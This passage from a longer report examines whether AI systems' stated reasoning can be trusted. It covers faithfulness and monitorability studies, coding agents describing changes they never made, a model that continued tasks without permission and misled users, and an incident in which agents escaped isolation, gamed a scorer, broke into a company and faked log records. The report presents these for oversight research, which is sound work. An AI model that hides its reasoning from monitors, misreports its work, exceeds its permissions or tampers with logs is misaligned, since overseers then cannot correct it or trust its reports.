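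*Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled experiment in which master's students inspected a design after the researchers had put faults into its structure and behaviour. One group had only the design, and the other also had the relevant slices of it. The students with slices made more correct decisions, were unsure less often and needed less effort.

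This is better evidence about review than the maintenance experiments, because the participants were looking for faults. But a slice contains only what the links lead to, so a reviewer may never see a faulty part that has no link. The slices also show which parts matter to a requirement, but not why anyone designed them that way.

No one appears to have published the equivalent experiment for design rationale, with planted errors and reviewers who had no part in the design. Karsenty's study of design documents counted how many of the designers' questions the documents answered, which is a different measure from errors found. A reasonable version would need at least three groups:

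| Every group gets the design and its requirements, plus: | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | How many errors reviewers find without reasons |
| The designers' reasons, with assumptions, limits and known gaps | Whether a good record helps |
| Reasons that are just as fluent but leave out the gaps | Whether a reassuring record does harm |

All the groups should have the same total time, because reading the reasons leaves less time for reading the design. Some of the planted errors should be visible in the design alone, like a bolt that is too short. Others should be detectable only by checking the design against a recorded limit, like a 6-watt motor on a battery chosen for 5 watts. The designers should write their reasons before anyone chooses the errors, because reasons written afterward may give the errors away. The researchers should also count false alarms, since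 a reviewer who objects to everything will find every error.

The amount of engineers' time required may be one reason why nobody has run this experiment. Suppose that reviewers find 40% of the errors without reasons and 55% with them, and that individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 15)², or about 28 reviewers in each group. Three groups would take 84 qualified engineers, or 168 days of work at two days each. If the true difference were only five points, each group would need about 250 reviewers.

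Experimenters also tend to plant the kinds of errors they can think of, whereas accident files contain real ones. For example, Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software is small enough to review in an afternoon, and JPL published its requirements. Researchers could disguise the software as the controls of a cargo drone, give every reviewer the height limit for using the touchdown sensors, and tell only half of them that unfolding legs can trigger those sensors.

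## When an AI system's stated reasons can be relied on

In that experiment, the reasons would come from the people who made the design. If a language model had proposed the design, a reviewer would first have to ask whether the stated reasons had influenced the choice.

Suppose a manufacturer asks a model to choose the infusion pump's battery and mentions that the chief engineer already likes the 40 watt-hour one. The model recommends that battery and justifies it with the usual calculation, that 5 watts for 8 hours requires 40 watt-hours. The calculation is correct, but if the model would have recommended the same battery for a 7-watt pump, the chief engineer's opinion determined the recommendation.

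Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasons match what determined its output. It is separate from legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow and check the text. The battery recommendation in this story is legible but unfaithful, while a page of cryptic shorthand could be faithful but almost unreadable. OpenAI trained models to write checkable maths solutions in order to improve legibility, so we can learn little about faithfulness from the results.

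### Three texts a model can supply

| Text | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer, known as the chain of thought | Facts, options and doubts that came up on the way | Influences that the model never wrote down |
| Explanation written after the answer | A case for the answer that someone can check | Whether that case decided the answer |
| Log of actions, kept by other software | Which files the model opened, which commands it ran and what came back | Why it did so |

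The text a model writes before its answer should contain something useful, because on a hard enough task the model has to write out some of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it writes the next piece of text. A longer chain of steps has to pass through the text already written, which serves as working memory. But a person may not be able to understand that reasoning, and it may not include the part a reviewer most needs. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but only from a tendency that later training could weaken.

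Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and an explanation written afterwards is part of the answer. The explanation will therefore tend to look helpful and harmless regardless of how the model reached the answer.

Outside reviewers often see little of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, it included summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should publish all of a model's reasoning, because a developer whose customers read it would be tempted to train it to look safe.

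A reviewer can use a log to check claims about what the model did. If the model reports that it simulated eight hours of battery use, the log shows whether it ran the simulation. If it then deleted the results file, the log records the deletion but not whether the model was tidying up or getting rid of a bad result. In tests on two small models, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only the actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning.

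### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness from the outside, by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours D.
3. If the model switches to D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the model switches its answer 200 times and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

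In another test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the final answer changes. If they change "8 hours" to "3 hours" and the model still recommends 40 watt-hours, the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer, though the model may instead have corrected the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a broader objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

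*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports the best-known rates at which models acknowledge hints that changed their answers. Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard knowledge tests. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. After further training with rewards that led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

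#### A replication with higher rates

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. They acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that its score was higher because his hints were more explicit and his criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, and that the model may also have changed since the first test.

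The scoring criteria greatly affect the results. Young scored the same 10,276 answers influenced by a hint in two ways. One method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the answers without them to a panel of three models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Word search, then panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
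| An expert favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data on the question gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the expert hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points. This may be because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present his opinion as their reason. Someone looking for undue influence could still use the mention to decide what to investigate, but someone who wants to know why the model chose D would need the stricter measure. Young didn't have anyone label a sample by hand, so we can't tell from the study which method is more accurate.

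The number of parameters a model used at a time barely predicted its rate, and Young found no consistent link between the rate and the length of the reasoning.

He did find that the models acknowledged the hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers, at about 87.5% versus 28.6% by a rough word count. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the models to select one option and didn't ask what had influenced them. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

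The problem also appears without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether lithium batteries are lighter than nickel ones, then yes again when asked whether nickel ones are lighter, with a plausible argument each time. At most one of the arguments can be sound. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

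A multiple-choice hint is also easy for a model to leave out of its reasoning, because copying an answer takes no working memory and so the model doesn't have to write the hint down. Korbak and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests in general for not separating what a model has to write down from what it merely tends to write down. A model that omits a professor's opinion might still have to write out a plan to sabotage a pump's software, if the plan is complicated enough.

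### How well the reasoning reveals misconduct

An AI system's stated reasoning can help someone watching for misconduct even if it isn't a faithful account, as long as it contains enough to raise suspicion. Researchers call this property monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, legibility and coverage (roughly, how much of the reasoning behind the answer is in the text). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

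Good evidence suggests that reasoning can be informative in this way. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. But they expected this advantage to be fragile. Developers might reward reasoning for looking good, or train so heavily on results alone that it drifts away from readable English. New architectures might also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

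OpenAI's researchers then built a broad set of tests. In the main kind, as described in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), they change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and see whether a monitor can infer the reason from the text. They found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, a longer safety report, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

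OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Both findings can be true, but they're hard to interpret together. If the flags came from a monitor that reads reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

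Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times so it can compute more before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. The evidence so far is mixed. In the study of small looped models, more loops made the reasoning less revealing on logic, science and engineering questions under stress tests, while results on the other five task types stayed fairly stable.

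#### A flawed reward can be enough

Developers can damage monitorability without directly changing the reasoning text or the architecture. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it were rewarded. In another, the model was told to write code that passed every test, but was rewarded for passing some tests and failing others. In a third, the model had to compare two equally good responses and was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini.

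By the end, the models violated the instructions in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning about how to stay within the limit.

This training did not penalize the models for revealing what they were doing. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what they are asked in the prompt, while the reward shapes what they do. The under-2% result from Chen and colleagues fits this explanation.

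The monitor was at a disadvantage because it saw the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer. On the first task, anyone who counted the words in the answer would have caught every violation. A model can also get these tasks wrong with little reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about misconduct that takes planning.

Training can also make a model's stated reasoning more informative. Yan and Hewitt had another model guess what the reward favoured and put the guess in the prompt during training. The trained models then wrote about the real reward much more often, and monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their output, and monitors got better at predicting unsafe behaviour. Whether such gains survive later training is still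 unknown.

### When coding agents describe their own changes

Software teams already review a great deal of work by AI systems. A coding agent is a model that edits a program and submits the change as a pull request, which contains both the new code and a description of it, so reviewers can easily compare the two.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Each score *s* ran from 0 to 1 and combined three signals:

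*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope compares the length of the description with the size of the change. File type checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and task type checks whether the wording suits the kind of job. The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as a bad mismatch. Suppose an agent claims to have added tests to the pump's software but changed no test files. If it gets 0.9 for scope, 0 for file type and 1 for task type, its score is (0.3 × 0.9) + 0 + (0.3 × 1) = 0.57, so the pull request counts as badly mismatched.

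Only 406 of the pull requests (1.7%) fell below the line, but the agents differed widely.

| Agent | Pull requests | Badly mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
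| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Two of the researchers also read 974 descriptions and found at least a partial mismatch in 432. In 45.4% of those, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or unfinished text.

Mismatched pull requests that developers accepted took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 for the rest. Much of the gap in acceptance rates comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and developers accepted only eight of those 234. Some were probably abandoned drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Developers would reject an empty change whatever its description, so those rejections don't show that reviewers spot misleading descriptions. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are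 about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. The researchers still found an association after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they don't claim that the descriptions caused the rejections.

The 115 mismatched pull requests that developers accepted are the worrying cases for a reviewer. When the researchers compared the score with their own reading of 600 pull requests, it had flagged 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real. Those figures suggest a true rate nearer 2.4% across the whole set, but this is a rough estimate because the 600 weren't a simple random sample. More importantly, the score doesn't test what the code does. If an agent wrote that its change stops the pump within half a second, and the code took five seconds, the description could still score 1.

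The study didn't score any human descriptions, so it can't show that agents are less accurate than people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for people. Most rejections of the agents' work were for reasons to do with the project, such as somebody else having already made the change.

### Compared with a human engineer

Engineers also rationalise, as the handrail's designer would by producing a load calculation after the fact for brackets that came from a leftover crate. None of the hint studies described here gave people the same test, so a rate of 25% or 75% doesn't show that a model is less candid than an engineer.

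A reviewer can follow up on a person's stated reasons and a model's in different ways. Asking the handrail's designer about the brackets may remind them of the crate. A model asked the same question writes another text, which may be based only on its earlier explanation. But a reviewer with access to the model can delete the sentence about the chief engineer, run the request 100 times and see how often the battery changes. This test isn't possible with an engineer, and it works only if the reviewer suspects the right sentence.

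A model can't lose a licence or be sued over a design, as an engineer who signs one can, so a person or company has to take responsibility for its work. A named party with something to lose has a reason to check the work before publishing it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff wrote that the company's system had generated the arguments for ten mathematical results but "we take responsibility for their correctness".

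Reviewers can also check a designer's justification against minutes, test reports and e-mails from colleagues who had no part in writing it and may have disagreed with it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are the logs kept by other software and the documents the model used. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a colleague because it may make the same mistake for the same reason.

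### Checking the claim instead of the reason

A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by checking each stated reason as a claim about the world, as Fok and Weld proposed for single decisions. If the figures for the pump's power draw, its running time and the battery's capacity are all correct, the battery is large enough, even though the chief engineer's opinion swayed the model.

This is a strong reply, and it applies to human designers as well. But it works only if the checked claims are enough to establish the conclusion. The three figures show that the battery is large enough, but not that it is the best choice, because a lighter battery of the same capacity might exist. Checking the stated reasons won't reveal that battery, because they don't include it. A faithful account of the model's reasoning might have shown that it involved no search for a lighter battery.

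Some stated reasons are also claims about what the model did, such as "I compared six batteries". A reviewer has to check those claims against the log.

#### OpenAI's mathematical results

An AI system's stated reasons are easiest to rely on in mathematics, because a complete proof is enough to establish its conclusion. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a Lean version might contain errors.

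Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. A computer would have rejected the same mistake in a Lean proof, because the next step wouldn't have followed.

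Without a Lean version, an expert has to read the manuscript, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

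Mohammed Abouzaid, who helped run an earlier test of AI proofs, told Scientific American that models make mistakes no human who understood the terms would make (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). This is one reason AI proofs are hard for experts to check, since a referee's sense of where errors usually lie is less useful.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it attempted. Seeing how those attempts went wrong would help readers judge how far to trust the manuscripts nobody has checked.

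#### A correct proof beside a wrong explanation

A Lean check can succeed even though the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At *x* = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)².

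The computer's result was correct because the theorem is true, but the written proof contained false algebra. A reader who took the result as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted that algebra as correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, announced in September 2026. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They take no position on whether the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s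 approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, provided the theorem is correctly stated there. No computer has checked the four-derivative bound, so a reader who wants to use that bound in other work can't rely on the Lean version.

The same paper has a good example of a model's output that readers don't have to take on trust. The researchers asked Astra to look for discrepancies in that part of the proof. After three and a half minutes, it reported the one about derivatives, with the page in the paper and the line numbers in the code. Anyone able to read both can check the discrepancy, so it doesn't matter how the model found it.

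### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what somebody stated formally. Engineers could prove that the pump's software signals the motor to stop within half a second of a nurse pressing the key. That proof would not cover a syringe whose plunger has come loose, because the plunger isn't in the software. Engineers could in principle have proved a similar statement about Ariane 501's guidance software. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it captures what the patient or the rocket needs.

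A proof also does not show where its ideas came from. OpenAI had taken responsibility for ten results, all of which had Lean versions. Scientific American reported that experts who read them said two of the most exciting drew on recent work by others without properly citing it.

Reviewers also need to be able to read the reasoning they are checking. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem, but the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered what to do with it. Mathematicians cannot check the claim until they can read the proof.

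Many plans can't be proved correct or fully tested in advance. Suppose a model proposes switching all 400 of a hospital's pumps to new dose limits in one night. A reviewer can check the number of pumps, compare each limit with the pharmacy's records and try the change on one ward. The trial won't show whether 400 pumps restarting together will overload the network, or how a tired nurse on another ward will respond to an unfamiliar alarm. The model has to estimate those things, and the reviewer has to judge the estimates before the results are in, so it matters a good deal whether the model left out a doubt.

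## What an AI system should hand over with a proposed plan

Reviewers can stop a bad plan for 400 hospital pumps only if the model that wrote it can't start carrying it out on its own. Eric Drexler proposes separating planning from execution in AI systems generally, an arrangement he calls an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited tasks with a budget and a schedule. People set the goals, use the criticism to choose among the plans, and reject most of them.

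Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts for its own goals, and whose plans may never leave its internal workings. He notes that large human projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, need many skills coordinated over time. He sees little to gain from merging the planning, decisions, work and auditing of such a project into one opaque process. He separates these roles without limiting ability, so a very capable model could fill any of them.

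The arrangement depends on the critics being independent of the planner and able to read the plan. Their independence is doubtful if the critics and the planner are copies of one model. As for reading the plan, Drexler argues that whatever carries it out must be able to read it, but says only that people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". The caveats matter because a critic can't tell from a command like "Erase disk group 2" whether erasing the disks is wise, even though the command is clear to a computer.

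Drexler remarks in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That is a sensible rule, but a critic who applies it needs to know what counts as a good explanation. The eight duties below are an attempt at a standard, based mostly on the engineering failures and practices already described.

### A plan to move a clinic's records

An invented clinic with 12,000 patients wants to replace its records system. It gives a model four instructions:

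1. Move every record to the new system and lose nothing.
2. Keep patients' allergies readable at all times.
3. Close the clinic for no more than one weekend.
4. Return the old server, which the clinic leases, by 30 June.

The model's plan has 40 steps, and six of them are irreversible: merging duplicate records (step 14), sending new record numbers to local pharmacies (21), texting login links to patients (26), ending the licence for the old software, which its maker no longer sells (33), erasing the old server's disks (36) and handing the server over (38).

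### The eight duties

#### Link every step to an instruction or a declared goal

Nobody asked for the erasure in step 36. The model was told to return the server and concluded on its own that the server shouldn't leave with readable patient data on it. The erasure is a derived goal, like the derived requirement for the infusion pump's overcharge circuit. The model should declare it so that somebody can refuse it.

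Models sometimes go beyond their instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it continued tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model also sometimes misled users about what it had done.

A model could technically fulfill this duty by linking all 40 steps to the instruction "move every record". The reviewer can test a link by removing its step and asking which instruction the plan would then fail to meet. If there is none, the link doesn't show why the step is needed.

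#### State the rejected options

The clinic may know something that makes a rejected option the better one, but it can't say so unless it sees the option and the reason for rejecting it. This entry is easy to fake by listing options nobody would choose, such as "do nothing". So before reading the list, the reviewer should write down the alternative that seems most obvious and then check whether it appears. The reviewer can also check the log of the model's actions to see whether the model looked up the price of an alternative it rejected as too expensive.

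#### Give each assumption a limit and a test

The limit was missing on Ariane 501, whose engineers relied on a margin that nobody had calculated. In the clinic's plan, "the copy is complete" should become "the new system holds 12,000 records", with a step that counts the records and stops the plan if the number is wrong.

Some limits are so loose that nothing could break them, such as "the copy is substantially complete". Others look strict, but no step in the plan checks them. A rehearsal on a copy of the data exposes both problems. The reviewer deletes one of the 12,000 records and runs the plan. If it continues with 11,999, the limit isn't working.

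#### Declare effects on other systems, resources and permissions

Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because two teams used different units for the same data, and a plan can have many points where one team's work depends on another's. Each step should list the systems it changes, the time, money and storage it uses, and the accounts and access rights it needs.

A model can write "no effects outside the new system" without having checked. The reviewer can test this claim by rehearsing the plan with an account that has only the declared permissions, so that any undeclared action fails. The rehearsal won't find systems that depend on the old server but that the plan doesn't touch. To find those, somebody has to check what connects to the server and ask the staff what depends on it.

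#### Attach evidence that the reviewer can rerun

To check a claim that "all tests passed", the reviewer needs the test itself, the data it used and the result the model predicts. A test that can't fail is worthless, such as a script that mistakenly compares the new records with themselves. To check that the test can fail, the reviewer can change one patient's allergy in a copy of the new system and run the comparison again. It should report exactly one difference.

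#### Mark when each reason was written

Each of the model's reasons needs its own date, just as a human designer's reasons do. The storage software should supply the date, because a model that writes its own could enter a wrong one. The reviewer then compares the date of the reason with the log. If the model chose a way to erase the disks on Tuesday and first gave a reason on Thursday, the reason is an explanation after the fact. An early date doesn't prove that the reason decided the choice, as the tests with planted hints show.

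#### List what is unknown

Some facts cannot be known before the plan runs, and the reviewer needs to know which of them the model is guessing. The model should list each missing fact with the step that depends on it. A general warning such as "Unforeseen problems may arise" does not help the reviewer, because it is true of every plan.

The reviewer can compare the list with the assumptions that have no test and, if the developer makes the model's reasoning available, with the doubts that appear there. A doubt that appears in the reasoning but not on the list is grounds for sending the plan back. But the developer shouldn't penalize the model for this mismatch in training, because the model might learn to leave doubts out of its reasoning.

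#### Keep the approved and executed versions identical

Boeing assessed the safety of one version of the MCAS requirements, but the FAA certified the 737 MAX with a later version. Software can prevent a similar mismatch by computing a fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The program that carries out the plan recomputes the code and does not start if it differs from the approved one.

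This is easy to get round in two ways. A step can be worded as vaguely as "fix remaining problems as needed", which permits anything without the text changing, so the reviewer should ask whether two technicians who followed the step separately would do the same thing. A step can also run a script stored elsewhere, which someone can edit after the approval, so the fingerprint should cover every script and settings file. If a count comes out wrong halfway through, the model has to stop and submit the changed steps for a new approval.

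### One full entry and one rejected entry

Here is the model's entry for step 36.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | 36. Erase the disks of the old records server. **Irreversible** |
| Serves | Derived goal: no readable patient data leaves the clinic. It arises from instruction 4 (return the server) |
| Options rejected | Keep the disks and pay for replacements: the lease forbids it. Extend the lease by three months: £900, and misses the 30 June deadline |
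| Assumptions, with limits and tests | The new system holds all 12,000 records with no differences (comparison in step 34). No other system reads the old server (no connections in the last 14 days) |
| Effects | Destroys all data on the old server. Takes six hours. Needs the server's administrator account, which step 37 closes |
| Evidence | Comparison script, both sets of input data and the expected result; the server's connection log |
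| Written | Goal and options on 2 June, before the model chose this step. Limit on connections added on 4 June |
| Unknown | Whether any system connects less often than every 14 days |
| Approved version | Version 3, with fingerprints of this text, the erasure script and the comparison script |

This entry is good even though the decision it describes is a mistake. The reviewer sees the unknown and asks the staff what runs monthly or quarterly. A nurse mentions the vaccination report, which reads the old server every three months and is next due on 1 July. Because the model listed the longer lease and its price, the clinic can choose it straight away. Rejecting that option was reasonable given the model's instructions, but only the clinic could decide that the report mattered more than the deadline.

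The reviewer rejects the entry for step 14, which merges duplicate records.

| Item | The model's entry | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Serves | "Data quality" | No instruction asks for this, and the model hasn't declared it as a goal |
| Options rejected | "Leave duplicates in place (lower quality)" | The obvious alternative is for a receptionist to confirm each pair |
| Assumption | "Records with the same surname, birth date and address belong to one person" | Twins who live together share all three |
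| Effects | "None outside the new system" | Step 21 sends the merged record numbers to pharmacies |
| Evidence | "Tests passed" | There is no test to run |
| Written | One date for everything, shortly before submission | The log shows the model choosing the matching rule two days earlier |
| Unknown | "None" | Nobody has counted the twins |
| Approved version | "The script may adjust its matching as needed" | Nobody can approve a rule that may change |

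The new system can't split a merged record, so the step could leave a twin who is allergic to penicillin sharing a record with one who isn't. Every box in the entry is filled in, so a program that counted completed boxes would give steps 14 and 36 the same score.

### How many steps to check

A reviewer may not have time to examine all 40 steps this closely. Suppose that two of them have unsupported reasons and that she checks ten at random. One of the two escapes if it is among the 30 unchecked steps, which has a probability of 30/40. The other then has to be among the remaining 29 unchecked steps out of 39. The chance of missing both is

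(30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 56%.

The chance of finding both is (10 × 9) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 6%, so a reviewer who finds one unsupported reason should keep looking.

The reviewer would do better to check all six irreversible steps and choose the other four at random from the remaining 34. She still checks ten steps, so if the two bad steps are equally likely to be anywhere in the plan, her chance of missing both is still 56%. But the clinic can undo any bad step she misses.

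This leaves fewer checks for the reversible steps. If both bad steps are among those 34, the chance that four checks miss them both is (30 × 29) ÷ (34 × 33), or about 78%. To get that below 10%, she would have to check 23 of the 34. These figures also assume that she always recognises an unsupported reason, which is optimistic. She has to draw the sample after the model submits the plan, because otherwise the model could concentrate on the steps it predicts she will check.

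Any claim that a step is reversible should be checked. The simplest way is to carry out the step on a copy, undo it and compare the result with the original. A step can also stop being reversible later in the plan. If step 9 copies the appointment records badly, the clinic can copy them again, but only until step 36 erases the originals. The reviewer should therefore treat step 36 as a deadline for finding errors in many earlier steps, and the plan should pause before that step for a fresh approval.

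### Who should hold each duty

| Who | What they should be responsible for | Why them |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Drafting the links, options, assumptions, effects and unknowns | It proposed the steps |
| The developer | Logs and dates that the model can't alter; keeping the model version that wrote the plan | It controls the software around the model |
| The deploying organisation | Clear instructions; a list of its systems and their owners; limited permissions; the fingerprint check; someone to answer for the plan | It knows its own systems and bears much of the harm |
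| The reviewer | Choosing the sample, planting faults, rerunning evidence and logging what was checked | The planner shouldn't choose its own test |

The model is responsible only for producing drafts, and somebody at the clinic has to answer for the result. The clinic also shouldn't assume that the model has information about the clinic's systems. If nobody tells the model about the vaccination report, the plan can't include a warning that step 36 will break that report.

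A small clinic probably has nobody who can plant faults in a database. It could hire a reviewer for a day, as long as the developer isn't also paying that reviewer. If it can't afford that, it can still restrict the account that carries out the plan and pay £900 to keep the old server for another three months.

### Reconstructing what agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got round the barriers meant to isolate them, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation that followed is the best recent test of which records outsiders need. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

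| Record | What the investigators learned from it | What they couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared | How they divided the work, and that most of it aimed at fooling the test's automatic scorer | Whether agents had altered or deleted any messages |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning | That agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, to help the group | What happened in short missing stretches of many transcripts |
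| Start and end times of each transcript | A rough order of events | The exact time of most actions |
| The main model involved | Nothing, because OpenAI had shut it away | How it would have behaved under other conditions |

The two big collections were more useful together because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and so connect an agent's stated reasons to what it did next. They also used tracing to check how complete their data was. They looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The same backward search can find design elements that have no requirement behind them.

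Missing timestamps caused a good deal of extra work. OpenAI said it didn't have the time or computing power to reconstruct when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. Dating every reason and action in the clinic's plan would take almost no effort if the software recorded the dates from the start.

#### Records that an agent can reach

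A log helps a reviewer check a model's claims only if the model can't change the log. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and setting it up left traces in the transcript, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. They had similar doubts about the messages, because by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access that probably let them delete messages.

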